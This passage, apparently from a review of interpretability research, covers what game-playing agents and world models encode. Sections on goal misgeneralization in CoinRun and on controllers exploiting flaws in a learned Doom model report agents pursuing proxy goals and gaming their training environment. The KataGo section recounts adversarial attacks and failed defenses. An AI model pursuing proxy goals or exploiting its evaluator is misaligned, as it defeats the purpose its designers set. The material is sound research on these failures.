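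The square where the third move would end was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Replacing the activations of the most influential of the 61 squares without a special role lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to take 50% down to 37%.

The researchers also found how some of this information reaches the first move. Each of Leela's layers has 24 attention heads, which separately transfer information between squares. One head in layer 12 often transfers information from the destination square of the third move to that of the first. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight for this pair to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger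 effect than setting all the head's other weights to zero.

A probe predicted the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network. Here the probe and the interventions gave consistent results about what the network encodes and where.

The researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't, so the positions were not typical. In 83% of them, the first two moves ended on the same square, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* confirms that the results depend heavily on the type of position. It reports effects of the fifth move in many types of puzzle and weak traces of the seventh, which seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. In puzzles with two good continuations,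 disturbing the squares for one often made the network choose the other, so Leela apparently considers more than one line of play.

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, Leela may not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move ranks first at a middle layer but the final output is a different move. Patching and probes gave similar results for these puzzles and for solved ones, though the effects were somewhat smaller for the forgotten puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward part of the network changed the choice. The change usually replaced a check or a capture with a quiet move.

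The researchers suspected that the late layers favor safe play. They estimated a direction in layer 13 that affects how much the network's moves reduce the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations to give threat reduction less weight. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with this change newly solved 519 and failed 129 that it had solved before.

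This is good evidence that a preference for safety affects the final choice. It is weaker evidence that the edit only restores answers the network had already found, because the edited network also solved about a third of the general-set puzzles that no layer had solved. Winning moves in chess puzzles are often sacrifices, so weakening the preference for safety could help even where look-ahead had found nothing.

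## Does training a network to predict the world improve its state representation?

Othello-GPT learned to represent a board that it never received as input, apparently because the board helps to predict legal moves. The Atari agents trained with PPO had only reward to learn from, and linear probes recovered less of the game's state from their features than from an untrained network's. A network that predicts the next screen gets an error signal from every pixel at every step, so it might learn more about the state. A network that predicts what happens next in an environment, usually given the agent's actions, is called a world model.

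### An encoder, a predictor and a small controller

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an agent from three networks and trained them separately. A variational autoencoder compresses each 64×64 color frame into a short vector *z*, from which a decoder can roughly rebuild the frame. An LSTM with hidden state *h* then predicts the next vector by estimating

$$p(z_{t+1}\mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$$

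where *a* is the action. The estimate is a mixture of five bell-shaped distributions, so it can represent distinct outcomes, such as a monster firing or holding its fire. Finally, a linear controller chooses the action:

$$a_t = W\,[z_t, h_t] + b$$

In a car racing game, *z* has 32 entries and *h* has 256. With three actions, the controller has (32 + 256 + 1) × 3 = 867 weights, compared with about 4.8 million in the other two networks. Only the controller learns from reward, while the other two networks learn from 10,000 episodes of random driving.

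The vector *z* has to encode what is visible now, and *h* has to encode whatever earlier frames reveal about the next one. A controller that received only *z* wobbled and missed sharp corners, averaging 632 points. With *h* as well, it averaged 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the task. Extra weights don't explain the gain, since a larger controller with 1,443 weights averaged only 788 from *z* alone. But Ha and Schmidhuber did not report a test with an untrained LSTM, which would also retain some information about earlier frames, so the result is better evidence that memory helps than that learning to predict does.

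The encoder also didn't always keep the details that matter for the task. In a scenario from the shooter *Doom*, it reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls, which has no effect on the game. In the racing game, it lost the road tiles, which earn the reward.

In the *Doom* scenario, the player has to dodge fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers entirely inside the LSTM's predictions, and some found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from ever firing. With little randomness in the predictions, controllers survived for an average of 2,086 out of 2,100 time steps in the predicted game but only 193 in the real one, less than the 210 for random play. With more randomness, they averaged 918 in the predicted game and 1,092 in the real one. A learned state can be good enough to produce plausible games and still be wrong in the situations that a controller learns to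 seek out.

### Dreamer's recurrent state-space model

Dreamer, a series of agents that learn from predicted experience, uses a design from Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. It splits the state into a deterministic part *h* and a random part *z*:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim p(z_t\mid h_t)$$

During training and play, the network also receives the observation *o*, and an encoder uses it to improve the estimate of *z*:

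$$z_t \sim q(z_t\mid h_t, o_t)$$

When the network predicts ahead, there is no observation, so it samples *z* from *p* instead. From *h* and *z* together, it predicts the image and the reward *r*. Leaving out averages over *z*, training minimizes the sum over time of

$$-\ln p(o_t\mid h_t,z_t) - \ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t) + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose an enemy is equally likely to turn left or right, and the new frame shows that it turned left. If *z* records the turn, *p* gave "left" a probability of ½ and *q* gives it 1, so the KL term is ln 2, or about 0.69. If an earlier frame already showed which way the enemy would turn, *h* could store this information, *p* would also give "left" a probability of 1, and the KL term would be zero. Minimizing the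 loss therefore tends to make the memory *h* store whatever makes the next frame predictable.

A purely deterministic model must predict a single outcome for the enemy, and with squared error its best prediction is a blurred average of the two turns. A purely random model can represent both turns but has difficulty retaining information, since it samples the whole state again at every step. On six simulated control tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that the deterministic and random parts both improved performance, and that the agent didn't learn at all without the random part. They suggest that randomness may also have made the agent's plans more robust, so we can't tell from the scores how much the randomness improved the state representation.

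*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version of Dreamer, which uses the same settings for very different tasks. *MuDreamer* (2024) points out that this version, too, has to pass all the information about an image through the model's state to rebuild it. But a small object such as a ball still contributes little to the reconstruction error, as it did for the VAE in Anand and colleagues' Atari tests.

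### What MuZero can leave out

MuZero plans with a learned model too, but never has to predict an image. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions:

$$s^0 = e(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The encoder *e* turns past observations into a latent state. The function *g* predicts the reward and the next latent state after an imagined action, and *f* predicts move probabilities *p* and a value *v*. Training runs the model forward for five steps and minimizes

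$$\sum_{k}\big[\ell^r(u^k, r^k) + \ell^v(G^k, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi^k, p^k)\big]$$

plus a penalty on large weights. Here *u* is the actual reward, *G* is an estimate of the total reward to come, π is the search's preference among moves, and each ℓ measures an error. No term compares *s* with the screen or with the true state of the game. If two screens differ only in the color of the sky, MuZero can give them the same latent state, while Dreamer has a reason to keep them apart. MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record for the average score on 57 Atari games.

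This approach aims for value equivalence, meaning a plan should earn the same total reward in the model as in the real environment. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) analyzes MuZero's training in these terms. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model can be good for decisions even if it reconstructs pixels poorly, and that a visually accurate model can fail if it misses what affects reward.

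MuZero doesn't fully achieve value equivalence either. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the rewards MuZero predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned, using 20 agents for Breakout and 30 for each of two control tasks. The predictions got worse as the actions departed from those of the policy that had collected the training data. During play, the search partly avoids this by favoring moves to which the policy network assigns high probability, for which the model is more accurate. The model may therefore leave out the consequences of moves MuZero rarely makes, as well as irrelevant scenery.

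The latent state can still resemble the true one. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. They passed a grid of positions and velocities through the encoder and plotted the resulting latent states. The grid was bent and stretched but still recognizable, and states with similar values were close together. This is a weak test of what MuZero omits, because position and velocity are the entire state and both affect how soon the car can reach the goal.

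De Vries and colleagues also plotted one successful run twice, first by encoding every real observation and then by encoding only the first one and predicting the later states. The two paths lay in different regions of the latent space because MuZero's loss doesn't require them to match. A probe fitted to encoded states could therefore fail on predicted ones, even if both contain the car's position.

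In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder that turned its latent states back into observations. The decoder accurately reproduced familiar Go and Gomoku positions, but it blurred the moving objects in Ms. Pac-Man and failed to reproduce the ball in Breakout. The reconstructions got worse as the model predicted further ahead, especially in the Atari games and beyond the five steps used in training.

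However, the training loss included the decoder's error, a term ordinary MuZero lacks, so training pushed this network to keep visual details. The ball's absence from the decoded images also doesn't prove that the latent state lacked its position. The agent averaged 359 points in Breakout, close to the 383 of an agent trained without a decoder, and it could hardly have done so without information about the ball. The decoder may have left the ball out because it covers so few pixels. A probe trained to predict the ball's coordinates would have been a better test.

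### Two Atari simulators under the probe

Zhang used such probes on IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models that predict Atari screens. In IRIS, an encoder turns each frame into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512, and a ten-layer transformer predicts the next tokens. DIAMOND is a diffusion model that gradually turns noise into the next frame. Its network narrows to a bottleneck and widens again, while skip connections carry details past the bottleneck.

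The table shows the linear probes' R² for Breakout, using the best layer of each world model.

| Probe input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only the ball shows a gain, because probes could already decode the paddle's position and the game score almost perfectly from the pixels. Even that gain is hard to measure because the controls gave strange results. The probe on the untrained network scored −1.14 for the paddle, although the probe on the pixels scored 0.999 and untrained networks did fairly well in Anand and colleagues' Atari tests. Scores near −1.2 suggest that the probes fitted noise in their training frames.

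A linear probe can, in principle, locate a ball from pixels. On a black background, it could weight each pixel by its column number, so that its output for a single bright pixel would be that pixel's column. But a 64×64 color frame has 12,288 values, and Zhang's probes were trained on about 8,000 frames. If the pixel probe used full frames, overfitting may partly explain its failure. Zhang also doesn't say whether the split between training and test frames kept whole games together.

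The results for individual layers are another problem for the claim that prediction improves the representation. IRIS's encoder, which learned to compress frames, already had an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position. The layers of the transformer, which learned to predict frames, scored between 0.84 and 0.85, so prediction seems to have added almost nothing to this score. But prediction should mainly add information that a single frame lacks, such as the ball's direction, and Zhang did not probe for that.

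In DIAMOND, the linear score for the same variable was as low as −1.45 in the early stages, rose to 0.81 at the bottleneck and then fell. At one later stage it was −0.27, but a nonlinear probe scored 0.91 there, so the information was still present in a nonlinear form. In Pong, the linear score at that stage was 0.95, so the sharp peak at the bottleneck depends partly on the game.

Zhang also shifted the activations in one of IRIS's middle layers along the probes' directions and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations, but we would expect a similar correlation for almost any direction. For small shifts, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift. Shifts of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 would then produce divergences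 in the ratio 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, which have a correlation of 0.96 with the shifts.

Zhang did not report a comparison with random directions, and the measure doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place. A shift of 40 along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of the same shift along the ball's direction. This may mean that IRIS relies more on the paddle, but it's hard to tell without knowing what changed in the predicted frames.

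### Edits that must produce the right future

In their test of velocity edits, described earlier, Liu and Chen did check whether the change was correct, by requiring the whole predicted path to match a simulation.

To find the edits, they recorded how the hidden state changed in 1,024 cases when the network observed an altered velocity. They extracted the four main directions of these changes, since one or two had been too few, and fitted a linear map from the current state and the desired velocity to an edit along those directions. They fitted the map only to changes in one component of an object's velocity, but it also worked when they changed both at once. A median of 90% or 98% of these edits passed, depending on the training data.

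Changing the hidden state along four directions was enough to set the new velocity. In a linear approximation of the network's dynamics, though, less than 3% of the effect remained in those directions after one step, and the rest had spread through the other dimensions. A probe direction that works at one moment may therefore not fully capture how the network stores a variable over time.

The failed position edits are weak evidence that the network lacks a usable code for position, and Liu and Chen do not draw that conclusion. They moved an object only slightly, and their basic test was so lenient that an unedited hidden state also passed it in all three networks.

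A network trained only on ordinary trajectories could already predict most cases in which both velocity components suddenly changed. Adding such cases to the training data reduced the typical error at the end of the prediction from 0.179 to 0.050. All these networks received the objects' positions and velocities as numbers, so the experiment shows how a network can use a state to make predictions, but not how it extracts one from pixels.

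### Large video models

V-JEPA 2, Meta's 2025 model, learned from videos by predicting the hidden parts of each clip. It predicts a learned representation of those parts instead of their pixels, so it doesn't have to predict the details of every leaf or brick. According to Liu and Chen's review of related work, Quentin Garrido and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained this way can acquire some intuitive physics without a built-in physics engine. Tests of this ability measure a model's behavior on videos of possible and impossible events, and a model could succeed without a separate, readable variable for each object's position.

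Sonia Joseph and colleagues studied video models in 2026 using probes and ablations. According to Liu and Chen, Joseph's team found that the direction of motion was distributed across a population of units, with no single compact coordinate for it. This resembles how the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 together represent orientation. A search for a single "motion unit" could therefore miss how the models represent direction.

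In a 2026 experiment, Nahid Alam shifted the activations of VideoMAE, a model trained to fill in missing patches of video, along a probe's direction. The shift changed judgments of whether an event was physically plausible, but it could have done so without changing the model's estimate of where anything is. New benchmarks such as CRONOS test whether a generative model's video changes consistently when part of the scene changes, but a good video doesn't show which activations produced it.

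### What the choice of objective changes

Training to predict observations can make more of the visible state decodable than training on reward alone, but it doesn't ensure that the network keeps the variables that matter most. The clearest evidence is still Anand and colleagues' Atari benchmark, where networks trained to predict the next frame scored better than an untrained network of the same design, but networks trained to reconstruct the current frame did not. Prediction over time therefore seems to matter. Jewon Yeom and colleagues reported a similar difference in 2026 for video models, whose representations were more relevant to actions when training included prediction over time.

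*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) provides a closer comparison within the second version of Dreamer than comparing Dreamer with MuZero, since those two also differ in architecture and in how they choose actions. In one test, the model learned its state representation without using errors in predicting reward, relying on the other training signals, chiefly the images. Scores rose in 15 games, fell in 22 and stayed level in 18. Reward therefore isn't always necessary for learning a useful state, though it helped in more games than it hurt. We can't infer from game scores which variables a probe would find.

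If designers know which variables matter, they can also train the network to predict them directly. Haodong Yan and colleagues tried this in 2026 with world models in the same family as V-JEPA, and Liu and Chen report that the added physical targets can improve planning.

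## When does an encoded state fail to carry over to new situations?

Training rewards a network only for using its state in ways that work on the training data. In the game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the right-hand end of every level, so training gives the same reward to an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that just runs to the right.

### A coin in the wrong place

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on screen images from levels where the coin was always next to the end wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was at a random reachable place. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than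 what earned the reward.

An agent can also pick up a coin just because it was in the agent's path. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper attributes the small difference to the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck, rather than to it seeking out the coin.

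PPO trains both a policy, which chooses moves, and a value estimate. Langosco and colleagues compared the value estimate on 950 images from different points in levels, with and without a visible coin. It was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through the wall in all 114 cases. Training had apparently taught the policy to move right and linked high value estimates to the wall.

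These tests don't show whether the agents had a coin detector. Hilton and colleagues found one in their CoinRun agent, and it usually raised the value estimate, so an agent can learn the feature even if the coin never moves. If Langosco's agents also had one, the failure was in how they used it. Mini and colleagues' maze agent is a clearer case because it encodes where the cheese is but still sometimes goes to the top right corner.

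Agents ignored the coin much less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere. In the maze, agents kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. Every CoinRun level already had a different layout, so variety in general isn't enough. These results add a condition to Hilton and colleagues' diversity hypothesis, which concerns whether features are interpretable. For an agent to use a feature correctly, the training data must also separate it from whatever usually accompanies it.

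Sometimes the training data don't determine how an agent should use the state it encodes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to follow shape rather than color.

### Rings of stones in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19×19. The empty points next to a connected group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling them all. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

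In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program whose code is public. This adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, a setting the researchers consider much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

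The adversary is a poor player that loses to amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

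KataGo receives the exact position of every stone but misjudges whether the ring is safe, which it has to compute from those positions. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. The activations were similar in layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the network in much the same channels. Because these are comparisons rather than interventions, they suggest where the problem arises but don't show that those channels cause the misjudgment.

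KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in a discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Because 3×3 convolutions work step by step, as with the bishop's diagonal in AlphaZero, a natural way to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals from stone to stone. In a simplified version, stone *s* has ℓₛ liberties, no two stones share a liberty, and the total that moves to the right after *k* steps is

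$$R_k(s) = \ell_s + R_{k-1}(s-1), \qquad R_0 = 0$$

Another total moves to the left in the same way, and each stone adds its own liberties to the totals arriving from both sides. In a straight chain of five stones with one liberty each, the middle stone gets 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, which is correct. Further steps don't change this result because the chain has ends. In a ring, the totals keep circulating and count the same liberties again. If 12 stones in a ring have 3 liberties altogether, a stone with none of its own gets 3 + 3 = 6 after 12 steps and 6 + 6 = 12 after 24. That is four times the correct count, so the ring seems safer than it is.

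Wu was more than 70% confident that this was the main reason. When he edited positions to break the ring but kept the group inside it surrounded, the misjudgment went away. Small rings, such as the stones around a single-point eye, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can cover them. He estimated that large rings in real danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, so training barely penalizes a simpler method that fails on them. He described the same error for eyes in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* recommends testing for miscounted eyes instead of liberties, because the effect on the network's predictions should be much sharper.

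### Defenses and other architectures

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further until it won again, still with rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses: later versions of this one, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other, and replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer.

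| Network under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defended network faced an adversary trained against it, so the rows rank the defenses only roughly. All these adversaries used rings, which varied in size and in what was inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human player, but a network that had learned to handle one variant often failed on the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that doesn't use a ring. It tricked KataGo into giving away two stones and won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well when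 KataGo searched more.

The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation. A transformer doesn't have to pass information from neighbor to neighbor, yet this one misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause and suspect training by self-play, where a network plays only opponents with the same blind spots. Their result shows that a network can have the weakness without convolution. But KataGo's own error could still come from miscounting, and a transformer could also learn a counting method that fails on rings. The other half of Wu's explanation, that large rings are too rare in training to matter, applies to both architectures. The transformer was also a weaker player, trained for 563 GPU-days compared with more than 15,000 for KataGo. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, calls it "just shy of superhuman".

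Combining convolutions with transformer blocks has given better results. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), trained a purely convolutional network and one with interleaved transformer blocks on the same million human games. In games starting from 24 openings that already contained rings, the original adversary beat the convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the mixed network 23.91% of the time. Because the training data were the same, this is good evidence that the architecture matters. However, Ju and colleagues don't report training a new adversary against the mixed network, the step that defeated every earlier defense.

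The networks also predicted who would own the ring's stones, with 1 for Black and −1 for White. The mean squared error of these predictions fell from 2.58 to 1.07. But a network that always answered 0, for complete uncertainty, would have an error of 1, so the better network presumably still gets some rings badly wrong.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with. KataGo added support for transformers in 2026, but the results so far give little reason to expect that changing the architecture alone will remove the weakness.

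### Do different routes lead to the same state?

The coin and ring examples each expose one error that researchers already knew how to look for. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues propose a general test of whether a model that predicts sequences keeps a coherent state. The model should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and when two sequences lead to different states, it should identify which continuations are legal in only one of them.

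Checking only the next move is too weak a test of whether a model tells states apart. In a corridor of four rooms, numbered from left to right, a step in either direction is legal from both room 2 and room 3, so a model that can't tell these rooms apart makes no mistake on the next move. But two steps right are legal only from room 2. For two sequences of moves, let *D* be the continuations that are legal in the state reached by the first but not in the state reached by the second, and let *D̂* be those the model allows after the first sequence but not after the second. In simplified form, the scores for telling states apart are precision (the share of *D̂* that is in *D*) and recall (the share of *D* that is in *D̂*). When both sequences lead to the same state, *D* is empty, so any continuation in *D̂* is an error.

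Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models met the usual standards for having learned the map, since they almost always predicted legal turns and a probe could decode the current intersection in more than 90% of cases. A model trained on random routes scored 100% at treating equivalent sequences alike when the test looked one turn ahead, but only 50% on the full test. Models trained on shortest routes did much worse. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from one of these models contained streets that don't exist and couldn't exist. Replacing 1% of the model's turns with other legal ones reduced the share of completed trips from nearly all to about two thirds.

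The position was therefore decodable, but the models didn't update and use it consistently. However, the full test is so strict that a model with an independent 1% chance of error at each turn would get about half of all 70-turn continuations wrong. A score of 50% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that half the map is wrong. The detour results are easier to interpret because they measure whether the taxi arrives. Detours also put a model trained on shortest routes into situations it has hardly seen, much as moving the coin does.

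Some models pass the test. Othello-GPT, the network that predicts legal moves, passed when it was trained on synthetic games. It kept producing nearly perfect games when the researchers replaced its moves with other legal ones. A version trained on championship games failed immediately. Good players leave most legal moves unplayed, so their games provide much less evidence about the rules.

In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues applied the same idea to what a model learns from a few new examples. If it organizes its inputs by state, then after a little further training on some new quantity, it should give similar answers for inputs with the same state. One of their transformers learned to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and did so very accurately. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, which follows Newton's law:

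$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The forces the model predicted didn't fit this law. The formulas that best described them made no physical sense and changed depending on which solar systems were sampled. The group concluded that the model relied on rules of thumb specific to its original task.

This is strong evidence that accurate predictions don't imply a reusable law of motion, but weaker evidence that the model lacked a coherent state. A planet's path is close to an ellipse, and a network can continue an ellipse from position and velocity without representing masses or forces. The original task therefore didn't require the quantity that the new one did.

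### Fractured representations behind a correct picture

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley suggest a more general reason for such failures in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They argue that gradient training tends to produce fractured representations, in which the network computes what should be one piece of information in several disconnected ways. These representations also tend to be entangled, so changing one behavior disturbs others that should be independent. The four researchers also question the common assumption that representations improve as networks get larger and perform better.

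The main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one image. Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its color, so running it at every pixel draws the picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked. For comparison, the researchers trained networks of the same design with gradient descent to reproduce the same images.

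A Picbreeder network and a gradient-trained network drew nearly identical images of a skull, but their internal representations differed. In the Picbreeder network, the hidden units divided the image into sensible, symmetrical parts. Changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the gradient-trained network, the hidden units drew irregular fragments, and changing single weights mostly distorted the skull. Comparing only the finished images would not reveal this difference. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as a gap between two kinds of equivalence, since representations that match on everything observed can still respond differently to an intervention.

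The skull example may not generalize, because the two networks differed in history as well as training method. The gradient-trained network had only one image to reproduce, so nothing in its training rewarded it for treating the two eyes as the same kind of thing. The Picbreeder network had a long line of ancestors that drew other images, and visitors probably favored images whose offspring varied in interesting ways. Running gradient descent on a long series of related images would help separate the effects of history and training method.

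Evidence from larger networks is mixed. InceptionV1's family of curve detectors and the shared board representation in the two-game Othello networks show that gradient training can produce orderly, reusable structure. But InceptionV1 also mixes cars and dogs in the same units, which looks like entanglement. Its separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads could be seen as fracture, although that separation is useful. KataGo's trouble with one variant of the ring after another is consistent with a fractured representation, but also with training data that contained too few rings.
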